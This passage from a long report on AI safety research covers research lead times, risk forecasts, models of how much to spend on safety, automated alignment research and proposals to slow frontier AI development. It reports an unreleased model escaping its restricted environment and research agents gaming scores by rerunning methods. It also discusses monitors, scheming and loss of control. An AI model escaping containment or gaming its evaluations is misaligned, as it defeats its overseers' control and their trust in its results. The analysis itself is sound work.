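| **Case to response** | 3 days | 21 months | About 10 days | Days | Response came first |

General warnings came years or decades before the harms, but they were too vague for an engineer to act on. For flattery, hacking and agents, direct studies came 19 to 28 months before the well-known case of each. This shorter lead time is probably the more useful measure, because a company can turn a direct study into a release test, but it isn't much time to invent a new safeguard.

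The cases also went wrong for different reasons. OpenAI could have tested for flattery but didn't. Researchers understood the danger from hacking and agents but could not offer a dependable defence. Emotional dependence is the clearest gap in the research itself, since the direct study in the table came after years of use and described users who were already suffering. Research and safeguards on biological weapons both came before any known harm, but outsiders cannot tell whether they prevented harm or the danger was smaller than people feared.

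The speed of the response seems to depend on who can see the problem. OpenAI and Anthropic acted within days when they had the evidence and could reverse a setting or close an account. Dependence develops slowly in private conversations, its causes are disputed, and the features that create it also keep people using the product. The main response to it came 21 months after Sewell Setzer's death, and only after a lawsuit.

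Five cases chosen because they are well known can't prove that research usually comes first. They leave out warnings that came to little. In February 2019, for instance, OpenAI held back its GPT-2 model for fear of mass-produced disinformation, and nine months later it reported no strong evidence of misuse. They also leave out harms that came as a surprise. Face-swapped pornography spread on Reddit in late 2017, before there was much research on preventing it, and fake sexual images are now a regular category in the AI Incident Database. Five cases like that one would have supported the opposite conclusion. A fair test would compare a list of warnings, drawn up before anyone knew which would come true, with a separate list of harms, but nobody seems to have compiled these lists.

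Hindsight also makes old papers seem more insightful than they were. Some early papers did warn about flattery, but thousands of others warned about dangers that nobody now remembers, and a safety team in 2022 had no easy way to know which to take seriously.

### Forecasts of severe harm

Estimates of harms that have not happened can rest only on judgement. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives no probability of catastrophe. It says that AI progress could plausibly slow, continue at its current pace or speed up dramatically by 2030, and that experts disagree widely about whether people could lose control of AI. It judges that AI systems lacked the capabilities to cause such a loss of control, based on evidence from before December 2025. The later Hugging Face incident was contained, so it doesn't refute that judgement, but it makes AI systems seem closer to having those capabilities.

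Surveys do give numbers, and the numbers differ enormously:

| Who answered | Question | Median answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment | 5% |
| The same survey, different wording | Chance of the same outcome because people cannot control AI | 10% |
| AI experts in a forecasting tournament, 2022 | Chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 | 3% |
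| Superforecasters in the same tournament | Chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |

Grace and colleagues received 2,778 replies to their survey of researchers. The second answer should not be higher than the first, because losing control is only one way AI could cause the outcome. Different respondents answered each version, but the discrepancy still suggests that many of them had no settled estimate and were reacting to the wording.

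In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, superforecasters, who have an unusually good record at predicting events over months or a few years, spent weeks exchanging arguments with the AI experts. They still ended up about eight times less worried than the experts. Their record is a reason to listen to them, though nobody has a record at predicting events that can happen only once. The experts know more about AI, but people who believe that AI is dangerous are more likely to become experts on its dangers. Both surveys took place before the agents and lawsuits described above, so they are poor evidence of what the same people would say now.

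Forecasts about a specific harm are easier to test. In 2025 the same institute asked 46 specialists in biosecurity and biology, along with 22 superforecasters, about the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median specialist put the risk at 0.3% a year. They thought it would rise to 1.5% a year, or about 14% over a decade, if AI could match a team of top virologists on the virology test. Most expected AI to reach that level after 2030. The test's creators found that o3 had probably reached it by April 2025, before the institute published the forecasts.

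The specialists were badly wrong about the speed of progress, and they may also have been wrong about its effect on risk. They forecast a fivefold increase in risk on the assumption that a model that can answer hard virology questions makes an attack more likely to succeed, but the trial by Hong and colleagues found much less benefit in the laboratory than test scores had led people to expect. These two errors would push the estimate in opposite directions, and there is no good way to tell which is larger. The specialists also thought that screening orders for synthetic DNA and RNA, together with better safeguards on models, would bring the risk back down to 0.4% a year. If they are right, the risk depends more on whether governments and companies adopt these measures than on almost anything else in the forecast.

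Other relevant capabilities have also grown quickly. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by late 2025 AI agents could reliably finish some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier. That is a doubling about every seven and a half months. In hacking, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated in December 2025 that the length of tasks models could complete was doubling roughly every eight months. Models' success rate on the institute's beginner tasks had risen from about 10% in early 2024 to 50%.

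At the institute's rate, the tasks an AI can handle would become five to eleven times as long in the 19 to 28 months between a direct study and a well-known case of harm. A safeguard that researchers had tested on the original models would then have to work on far more capable ones. Longer tasks don't necessarily mean more damage, since defenders can use the same models to find and repair weaknesses. But they have to repair those weaknesses before attackers exploit them, and many hospitals and small businesses take months to install an available fix.

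## How much research is needed before serious harm becomes likely?

Safeguards have to be ready before the capabilities that make them necessary, so it would be useful to know how much research is enough. Some people have tried to answer with a total amount of work, a share of the industry's effort, or an economic calculation. Others would instead require each developer to show that its system is safe, however much research that takes.

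### Adding up researcher-years

Suppose that making AI safe is a job of fixed size, like digging a canal. With 600 technical FTEs and growth of 21% a year, roughly McAleese's figures for 2025, the work done after t years is:

researcher-years = 3,150 × (1.21^t − 1)

The figure of 3,150 is 600 divided by the natural logarithm of 1.21. Nobody knows how big the job is, so the sizes in this table are invented.

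| Size of the job (researcher-years) | Years needed, starting with 600 people | Years needed, starting with 1,200 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| 10,000 | 7.5 | 5.0 |
| 100,000 | 18.3 | 14.8 |

Doubling the AI safety workforce today would complete 10,000 researcher-years of work two and a half years sooner. However much work is needed, doubling the workforce would save at most 3.6 years, because a field growing at 21% a year doubles in that time anyway. The finishing date depends far more on the amount of work. If the estimate is 10,000 researcher-years and the true figure is 100,000, the predicted date will be more than a decade too early.

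The amount of research needed may also grow as models become more capable. The formula treats researcher-years as interchangeable, so under it 1,000 people working for a year would achieve as much as ten people working for a century.

### Work that more people cannot speed up

Some research steps have to follow one another. Nate Soares's 2022 post *a note about differential technological development* gives a toy example in which aligning AGI takes 1,000 researcher-years. Of these, 900 split into five-year pieces that people can work on in parallel. The other 100 consist of four pieces that each take 25 years from start to finish. According to the formula above, a field of 600 people would complete 1,000 researcher-years in about 17 months. With the serial work included, the field would need at least 25 years, even if it hired 6,000 people.

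Soares was arguing against researchers who justify capability research by saying it helps alignment more than it advances capabilities. If AGI is 26 years away and their work brings it forward by two years, nobody can finish the serial pieces in the remaining 24 years, even if the same work delivers the other 900 researcher-years.

He thinks that observing how existing models behave is mostly parallel work, because many people can do it at once, and that finding the right concepts for thinking about minds and goals is mostly serial. In the worst case, the serial work has to wait for a new generation of researchers. If he is right, the boom in safety papers is less encouraging than it looks. Agent foundations, the most theoretical subfield, made up under 1% of the 2025 safety papers that Silva and Oduro counted.

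The 25 years in the example are invented too, and readers of *a note about differential technological development* challenged the idea behind them. One pointed out that engineering goes much faster with more people, as in wartime. Someone replied that alignment is not yet a well-defined engineering problem, and that large teams will become useful once somebody has worked out how to do it in principle. Another reader thought that rough practical know-how about alignment might be good enough for AI at about human level, and that AI could then help with the next step. A third objected that people may need the results of parallel research to learn which serial work is worth doing.

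The last two objections seem stronger than the first. Some safety research is almost certainly serial, but nobody has measured the longest chain of dependent steps. A decade after researchers described the problem, there is still no reliable way to make AI agents respect unwritten limits. This fits Soares's view but doesn't prove it, since the reason could be that the work is serial, that too few people tried, or that the problem is very hard.

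### Early work and late work

The formula also gives a year of research now the same value as one in 2032. This matters because much of the work in a growing field comes late. In the example, half of the 10,000 researcher-years would come in the last two and a half years.

Toby Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) gives reasons for both early and late work. The main argument for waiting is what he calls nearsightedness. Someone who spends a decade on a distant danger may find that it was the wrong danger, or that mainstream researchers would have solved it anyway. Later researchers know more and have better tools. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

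Other kinds of work are worth more when people do them early. These include correcting the field's direction, and also training researchers or building organisations, because the benefits last. Ord suggested that an early hour spent recruiting people could produce a hundred hours of work later. Serial work also has to start early, but he was least certain about this factor. The examples he knew from business involved delays of a couple of years at most, far less than Soares's 25.

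Ord added another argument for early research, which he credits to Owen Cotton-Barratt. If the danger arrives sooner than expected, few people will have worked on it by then, so each extra researcher-year will have made more difference. Some early research is therefore a good hedge, even for someone who expects the danger to come late.

Ord recommended a decade of mostly preparatory work, followed by more direct research on specific risks. At the time, surveyed experts gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving by around 2040 or 2050. That decade is over and many people now expect faster progress, so by his reasoning the balance should have moved towards direct research. Ord has since argued in *Broad Timelines* that nobody has enough evidence to say when AI will transform the world, and that people working on the problem should plan for a wide range of dates.

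### A third of the budget

A target for safety's share of AI research effort doesn't require an estimate of how much safety research is needed. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) called on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. *Science* published their paper, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, in May 2024.

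They gave several reasons for spending much more. Only an estimated 1–3% of AI publications were about safety. Companies can improve capabilities by training bigger models with more computing power, but safety problems are unlikely to go away as models improve. So few people had worked on many of these problems that extra effort might achieve a lot. And being unprepared would do far more harm than preparing too early.

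These are good reasons to spend more than 3%, but they don't show that the figure should be one third. The paper's only explanation for the figure is that it would be comparable to spending on capabilities. That holds only if capability research also takes about a third and the rest goes to something else, such as product development. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody knows whether technical work can solve the problems in time, so they don't claim that a third would be enough.

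Their third includes reducing bias, making systems more robust, testing for dangerous capabilities and defending society against misuse. This is closer to ETO's broad definition than to the frontier one. A company could therefore reach much of that third by reclassifying work it already does. For example, it could count training on human feedback as either safety or product development.

Anthropic estimated that about 6% of its research computing power went to safety in one week of 2026, which is the best public figure for a frontier developer. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, cites the estimate in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026). The share would have to be five or six times as large to reach a third. The estimate relied on rough labels, and computing power is only one part of a budget.

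A commitment set as a share of a company's resources, like OpenAI's promised 20%, can grow with the company. That helps if the amount of safety research needed rises with capabilities.

### Minimum shares of computing power

In 2026, the AI Futures Project proposed rules for how AI developers use their computing power. As Gan describes the proposal, a developer would have to reserve a minimum share for customers and another for safety research that it conducts transparently. The proposal would also limit which model the company can use for research and set a monthly ceiling on risk. Chips reserved for customers cannot be used to train a stronger model, so the rules would slow capability research as well as provide computing power for safety research.

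Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, wants companies not to use their vast computing power to improve models, which would force a slowdown. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) explains why they are unlikely to do this voluntarily. They need to stay ahead of competitors to earn back the money spent on scaling AI, which Goldman Sachs expects to exceed $7 trillion over five years.

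Some of these rules would be easier to enforce than others. A cloud provider can see whether a customer is training a model or running one. Telling safety research from capability research is much harder, partly because honest safety research can also make a model more capable. Gan notes that Anthropic plans its computing power as a single pool instead of tracking each use, so even the company lacks the records an auditor would want. The voluntary accord that six AI and chip companies signed at the White House in September 2026 sets no amount for safety research.

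### What a cost-benefit calculation gives

An economist would increase spending until the next dollar did more good somewhere else. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, applies this idea to extinction. In his model, people divide their income between consumption and reducing a one-time risk, and those who survive enjoy the rest of their lives. At the best level of spending:

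s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V

Here s is the share of GDP spent on reducing the risk, and δ is the risk. η, the effectiveness of spending, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. V is the value of a person's remaining life, in years of consumption. Jones starts with inputs he considers low: an effectiveness of 0.01, a risk of 1%, and a life worth 180 years of consumption. Multiplying them gives 1.8%, so society should spend almost 2% of GDP.

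The full model lets the effectiveness of spending fall as society spends more. It uses these inputs:

| Input | Baseline | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of extinction within the period if nobody spends anything | 1% | Assumed |
| Part of this risk that spending could ever remove | 50% | Assumed |
| Part of the removable risk that a full year's GDP would remove | 50% | Assumed |
| Length of the period | 10 years | Assumed |
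| Value of a life | $10 million | Standard figure for US government agencies |
| Weight on future generations | None | A cautious choice |

With these inputs, the best amount to spend is 15.8% of GDP a year, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Jones then ran 10 million simulations, drawing the uncertain inputs at random from wide ranges. The best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs, but zero in a third, because the risk was very small or spending did too little to reduce it.

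Even 1% of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year, according to a Stanford article about Jones's work (Gilson, 2026). That is over 600 times what the main philanthropic funders gave to AI safety in 2025, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because Jones's spending includes anything that lowers the risk. He compares it with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP, mostly by cutting back on economic activity, in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. By the same logic, his total would include income that companies lose by developing AI more slowly, so it is not a research budget.

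The baseline result also has an arithmetic problem. Jones calculates that removing all the removable risk would be worth 60% of one year's GDP. Yet spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years costs 158% of a year's GDP and removes only two-thirds of that risk. The reason seems to be that the model measures the value of life in single years of consumption but counts the cost of a ten-year programme as if people paid it for only one year.

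If all ten years of costs are counted, the baseline answer becomes zero, and spending is worthwhile only when the risk is above about 2.4%. A risk of 5%, the median answer in the survey of AI researchers, would justify spending roughly 8% of GDP a year, while the superforecasters' 0.38% would justify none. This comparison is rough because neither group was asked about a single decade. Concern for future generations justifies much more spending. If people give them the modest weight that Jones tries in one variation, a 1% risk justifies spending about 2.6% of GDP.

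Jones's broader point can still hold after the correction, since a risk of a few percent is enough to justify enormous spending, but his specific percentages should carry little weight. The effectiveness of spending is an even bigger problem because it is essentially unknown, and correcting the algebra doesn't change that. In the simulations, spending a year's GDP could remove anywhere from 0% to 99% of the removable risk.

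### Taking computing power from customers or from research

Jones's model doesn't specify what the money buys. Gan models a frontier developer that divides its computing power between capability research (50%), safety research (5%) and customers (45%). The developer starts with AI that can automate coding and, 18 months later, has AI that outperforms the top human experts. At any time during this period it might permanently lose control of its AI. The hazard rate, the chance of this per month if it has not happened yet, is:

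hazard rate = (risk from time + risk from progress) × e^(−S)

The risk from time builds up every month that a dangerous model exists. The risk from progress comes from each step up in capability, no matter how quickly the developer takes it. Adding about 0.7 to S, the stock of safety knowledge, halves every later risk, so knowledge is more valuable the earlier researchers gain it.

Safety knowledge grows faster when safety research receives a larger share of computing power, but with diminishing returns. Gan assumes that half of the usual learning needs no dedicated computing power, because the company learns from watching its models in use. The other half grows with the square root of safety's share. Doubling that share from 5% to 10% therefore speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

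The extra computing power for safety research can come from customers, who then get less service, or from capability research, which delays better models. Gan limits the total loss to customers and looks for the allocation rule that lowers the risk most. In the main case, customers lose 11.5% of the service they would have received over the 18 months. If safety research gets a constant 14.8% of computing power, with all the extra taken from customers, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 58%. If it instead starts with over a third of computing power and falls back to 5% halfway through the rise in capability, the chance is 51%.

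Larger sacrifices lower the risk further, and slowing capability research becomes more useful:

| Service that customers give up | Risk if only customers pay | Risk if research may also slow, and customers can use its chips afterwards | Risk if research may also slow, and they cannot |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 11.5% | 51% | 51% | 50% |
| 34.5% | 36% | 34% | 28% |
| 69.1% | 30% | 21% | 15% |

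The columns differ in whether customers can use the chips that capability research no longer needs once the developer has finished. If they can, they lose a lot when the finish is delayed. If they can't, less is lost by delay, and some of the chips for safety work should come from capability research too.

Whether extra safety work should take computing power from customers or from capability research also depends on how much research already uses. When research has a large share, taking a little away causes only a short delay. In Gan's calculations, once capability research's share passes 64%, taking computing power from it does less damage than taking it from customers, whatever customers can use. Anthropic's accounts show that at least 73% of its spending on computing power in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers. Gan concludes that such a company should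 slow capability research to do more safety work. But the 73% includes free users as well as research, so research's share could be below 64%.

Gan assumed the starting risk, taking 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project and also trying 25%. In both cases the best rule removes about half of the total hazard, which lowers the 25% risk to 14%. A starting risk of 5% falls to 2.6%. The model can therefore help compare ways of reducing a risk, but it is not evidence that the risk is large.

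The size of the reduction depends heavily on how productive safety research is, and the model's estimate of that productivity has a weak source, because it is inferred from a judgment about regulation. The AI Futures Project judged that a strict system of regulation would cut the risk from 75% to about 40%. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a companion paper, describes a system in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. Gan treated the 40% as if it were the effect of a 12-month pause at the start, and worked out how productive safety research would have to be for a pause to achieve that. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), another companion paper, calls this step a modelling assumption.

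Gan also assumes that the danger ends after the 18 months, perhaps because AI that is still under control can help align its successors. When he drops that assumption but keeps research equally productive, a constant rule with the same 11.5% sacrifice leaves the chance of catastrophe above 99%. In another version, where research is weaker, transfers poorly to stronger models and also speeds up capabilities, the chance is 98%.

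Gan chose the 11.5% and asked how best to use it, whereas Jones tries to work out how much society should give up. Gan says that testing the model would require measuring how much particular safety work lowers the assessed hazard. Counting papers or researcher-years can't substitute for this, since a hundred papers could leave the hazard unchanged.

### Making the developer prove it

A regulator could avoid all these estimates by requiring developers to make a safety case. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues recommend this for frontier AI and point to aviation, medical devices and defence software, where companies already do this. The developer would identify what could go wrong, describe its safeguards, and give evidence that the system will stay within limits set by the government. Independent experts would check the argument, and the developer would be liable if its claims were false. If the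 research didn't support the case, the developer would have to do more or not go ahead.

Requiring proof that an AI system is safe has an advantage over setting a fixed research budget, because the amount of research adjusts to the difficulty of the problem. It may also be easier to agree on. People who expect AI to stay fairly weak have little reason to object, because a weak system is easy to prove safe, and people who expect AI to become dangerous get a strict test when it is needed.

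But regulators would still have to decide how much risk to accept. In the AI Futures Project's example, the regulated companies still have about a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe, which no aviation authority would call safe. Suppose, for illustration, a government instead allowed a 1% chance over 18 months, or about 0.06% a month. A developer would need roughly 450 years without a catastrophe to show with 95% confidence, from experience alone, that it met this limit. A safety case for frontier AI therefore has to rely on reasoning about how the system works and on tests for smaller failures.

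Bengio, Hinton and colleagues point out that current tests can show that a model has a dangerous capability but can't reliably show that it lacks one, since a slightly different prompt or some extra training may bring it out. They ask for large safety margins until the tests improve. With current tests, a strict regulator might have to refuse every highly capable model for years, and a lenient one might accept a well-written argument with little evidence behind it.

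Safety cases are still the most defensible of these standards for severe harm, because they put the burden of proof on the company that wants to proceed. They work only if the assessor has the power to reject them. They also give researchers the goal of producing evidence that would convince a sceptical assessor, which is clearer than a target number of papers or percentage of a budget.

### Harms that need something other than research

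Preventing many everyday harms requires enforcement more than further research. OpenAI's flattering update reached users because the company had no release test for flattery, which researchers had already measured. Another thousand researcher-years would have made little difference to that launch, but a rule requiring the test might have stopped it. Researchers still need to find out which chatbot features cause emotional dependence, but companies can limit how children use chatbots without waiting for the answer.

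Jones's model covers only extinction and Gan's only loss of control, so neither can show how much to spend on other harms. A funder who applied either model's results to AI safety in general would probably spend too much on research and too little on enforcement.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raise a different objection. They argue that society should concentrate on resilience, which means expecting some AI systems to fail or reach people who would misuse them, and preparing to limit the damage. Hospitals can keep backups that an intruder can't reach, and companies that make synthetic DNA can screen their orders. These defences also work against attackers who use a model with no safeguards, whereas safety research at Anthropic or OpenAI can't guarantee protection against them. Nor do the defences depend on predicting when a particular capability will arrive.

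Bengio, Hinton and colleagues include resilience in their research agenda but don't think it can replace the rest. They expect AI systems to become able to get around defences people have built, and argue that defenders will then need powerful AI systems of their own. Those systems would have to be safe and aligned first, so resilience would still depend on safety and alignment research.

How convincing this is depends on the harm. A business can recover from most cyberattacks, and improving its defences is probably worth the money whatever happens to AI. A pandemic is harder to recover from, though screening and vaccines could make one less likely or less deadly. If people permanently lost control of AI, recovery might be impossible, so the case for doing the research beforehand is strongest for that harm.

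## Can more people, automated research or slower development close the gap?

Safeguards can be ready sooner if more people work on them or if AI systems do some of the research. Developers can also slow down, which gives everyone longer to prepare. In late 2026, people are trying all three approaches.

### More people and money

An estimated 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish AI safety fellowships in 2026, about twice the 1,100 FTEs that McAleese counted in the whole field a year earlier. The numbers aren't directly comparable, because many fellowships last only a few months and some people probably do more than one. But MATS reports that 80% of its fellows from before 2025 went on to work on AI safety. If only a third of the 2026 fellows did the same, the field would gain around 750 people.

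Most new recruits would be juniors, and the field is short of senior researchers to supervise them. Organisations that can't offer much supervision look for people who can work independently from the start, which few beginners can do. Money doesn't fix this quickly, since it takes years to learn to choose a good research question and notice when a result is wrong. Security engineers are scarce too. Nearly half the vacancies at AI companies on the job board of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, called for security skills, but few safety programmes teach them.

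More money is probably coming. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026 and raised $81.3 billion, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). That money belongs to the company, but a listing makes it easier for employees to sell shares and donate some of the proceeds. In July, Leicht predicted that many people at frontier developers would soon become very rich and that many of them might spend money on AI policy. Nobody knows how much they will give. Employees of a newly listed company often have to wait months before they can sell, and Anthropic's shares briefly fell below their offer price within two weeks.

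Leicht worries that the donors will find only a few policy organisations able to use the money. The donors could then give those groups far more than the groups can spend well, which might provoke a political backlash, or they could give nothing. He wants people to build a wider range of organisations before the money arrives. Technical research is similarly limited by a shortage of grantmakers. Longview Philanthropy went from four grantmakers to ten in a year, and Coefficient Giving tripled its technical safety team, but they may not be able to grow much faster without hiring worse people. New donors would still be useful if they paid for projects that Coefficient Giving turns down, since so much of the field depends on its judgement.

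### How often does anyone check the findings?

If better work by existing researchers matters more than extra papers, as the team behind the conference tracker says, researchers could start by checking each other's findings more often. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) examined ten alignment papers in a pilot study and found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red-team test of its main claim.

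With a sample of ten, the true share could be as high as 27.8%, the top of the 95% confidence interval. One person made all the judgements. A fuller study, with at least 30 papers and two people coding them, was still in progress in July.

The measure also disadvantages new papers, because other teams usually attempt replications after publication, when the original paper can no longer cite them. *The Attacker Moves Second*, which broke most of the twelve defences it tested, would not count in favour of any of the original papers. Its results are also a good reason for more checking, because most of those papers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded.

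Replication might suit the surplus of junior researchers. The claim and the method already exist, so a beginner needs less guidance than on an original project, and a failed replication is a useful result. But conferences and employers mostly reward new findings. Nine of the ten papers in the pilot discussed their own limitations, so researchers seem willing to admit weaknesses. Admitting them does not replace a test by someone who would be happy to find the claim false.

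### Letting AI do the research

AI systems could ease the shortage of researchers by doing some of the research themselves. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues say that alignment has far more exciting research directions than people to pursue them. They built AI agents that outperformed human researchers on one open problem, how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision.

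In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested automated research on ten problems: sycophancy, jailbreaks, prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in the data a model processes), power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking and concealing uncertainty. The work came out of a fellowship programme run by Anthropic.

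For each problem, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any results. A monitor, also running on Opus 4.8, rejected methods that took shortcuts, such as training on the test questions. The agent then trained a small open model for about half an hour on one chip, received a score, shared it with the other agents and tried again.

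The score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

gap closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score, depending on the problem. A model that goes from 60% to 90%, for example, has closed three-quarters of its gap. Chen and colleagues combined the results from several benchmarks with a geometric mean, so a method that failed to improve any one of them scored zero overall. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

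For comparison, 28 safety researchers contributed 30 ideas on seven of the ten problems, spending up to eight hours on the task. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* highlights the result for deception, where the agents closed 85% of the gap and the researchers closed 20%. But that compares the best of about 150 agent attempts with the average of six researchers. Anthropic puts Claude's advantage over the best human proposal at only 20%.

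The people also never saw a score, so they couldn't revise their ideas. Anthropic therefore treats the result more as evidence that Claude can find promising methods for people to refine than as a direct comparison. A fairer comparison would give researchers the same feedback and the same 48 hours, but that would be expensive. The agents' lower cost is an advantage. Five agents running for 48 hours at $4 an hour each cost $960 in model fees, less than the $1,200 that one researcher would earn for a full eight hours at the study's rate.

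The check for side effects was fairly loose and could miss drops of up to about 11 to 13 points. The chosen methods made the models worse at following instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. If the methods had no effect on this ability, the chance of seeing ten declines out of ten would be roughly one in a thousand.

Anthropic also ran a test closer to what it would need in practice. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours correcting an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8 and closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the finished version. That is impressive, but Sonnet was optimising its score on the same kind of audit used to measure the result. The two models also scored 156 and 158 on Epoch AI's capability index, so the test provides little evidence about whether a weak model can correct a much stronger one.

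### Why some research is harder to automate

A benchmark scores an agent's work quickly, regardless of how convincing the agent's argument sounds, so the agent can be wrong many times and still make progress. Much of the most important safety research has no such benchmark. If an agent concludes that a new model isn't hiding its aims, somebody has to judge the evidence, and a mistake could go unnoticed until the model does serious damage.

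*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that people would miss more errors in automated research than in human research. Training tends to leave the errors that reviewers are least likely to catch, and AI mistakes may not look like the human mistakes reviewers know. Some arguments may be too hard for people to evaluate. Copies of one model are also likely to make the same mistakes. If a reviewer misses a certain flaw 20% of the time, three independent reviewers would all miss it 0.8% of the time, but three copies with exactly the same blind spot would all miss it 20% of the time.

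Developers could automate the experimental work first. *Can we safely automate alignment research* suggests using AI agents to test and improve the methods for evaluating research done by AI, including scalable oversight and ways to detect scheming. That order seems right, but it works only if developers wait for those methods before trusting AI with the harder questions, and if the agents doing the early work aren't scheming themselves. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents rerunning the same method to get a better score by chance. They caught it partly because the agents weren't trying hard to hide it.

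Even reliable automation might not close the gap, because capability researchers can use the same tools. An agent that proposes a training method, tests it and tries again can optimise for a coding benchmark as easily as for a deception benchmark. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, METR found in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. Safety research would have to speed up by a similar amount to keep pace. Chen and colleagues worry that it won't, because some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, while feedback on capability is easier to get.

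### Slowing development

In 2023 an open letter called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, didn't sign it. He thought the models of the time were too primitive for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones.

By September 2026 Amodei had changed his mind about slowing down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used it to advance alignment. He linked his plan to the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*. He wanted outside evaluators with employee-like access to every frontier developer, common limits among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt to coordinate with China. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*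 adds that he would use the time for interpretability and testing as well. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX supported him, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*.

OpenAI had already paused some of its frontier training in August, after an unreleased model escaped its restricted environment (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, after further security failures. Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi*, a Turkish news report from December, says it's unclear whether that pause has ended.

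Anthropic says it slowed development without an incident forcing it to. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced on 30 November that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, from November to January. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Safety research is exempt, so it gets a two-week head start with each such model. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, initially 60 to 90 days.

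The AI Futures Project estimated how much time these measures would gain. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives the median results, which are very uncertain:

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days' wait before using a new model to build the next | About 2 months until AI can fully automate AI research, and 3.5 to 5 months until it can do nearly all white-collar work |
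| 14 days' wait | About 2 weeks and 4 weeks, for the same milestones |
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2 to 3 days until dangerous capabilities |

The last delay is so short because other research continues in the meantime, though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this delay. The estimates for the waiting periods assume that developers keep observing those periods throughout the rapid progress ahead. On this model, even the proposed law would gain less than half the shorter period that Amodei said could make a large difference.

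That is why some critics think Amodei is asking for far too little. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the driver should stop the car, not just slow down. Lifland also wants to pause AI research as soon as possible. He believes making the risk very small will take many years, even with help from AI researchers. Amodei's year or two and Lifland's many years are both judgements that aren't based on a measurement of the remaining safety work.

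### The case against slowing down

President Trump rejected a slowdown in September, and Mills quotes him as saying, "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, had said in June 2025 that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei says about AI, and argued that open development makes the technology safer. Akshay Krishnaswamy of Palantir, a data software company, told Mills that people can work out how to expand AI safely, partly through open models. Openness lets more people look for faults, but it also lets anyone remove a model's safeguards, so it works better against accidents than against misuse.

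Competition with China is the more serious objection. If only American companies slow down, the size of their lead limits how long they can do so before a Chinese developer reaches the dangerous capabilities first. Amodei rejects a full pause partly for this reason. He wants to protect the lead by restricting China's access to advanced chips and preventing the theft of models. Lifland thinks the lead is far too short for the slowdown he considers necessary, so he wants an international agreement.

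Chip restrictions may make that agreement harder to reach. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that China dismissed Amodei's plan as a "Cold War playbook", and that the state-run *Global Times* accused him of trying to exclude China from AI governance. The United States and China have since moved to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which is useful but falls far short of limiting development. Although competition with China is a strong argument against a long pause by one country, it is a weak argument against a 14-day wait, which would use up very little of any lead large enough to matter.

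A company that slows down alone also risks falling behind its competitors. OpenAI said in an essay on 30 November that its September pause came "at a real competitive cost", according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. It proposed that developers show they have sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. Shared standards would keep cautious companies from falling behind, but Webtekno notes that OpenAI suggested no way to enforce them.

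### Does the extra time go into safety?

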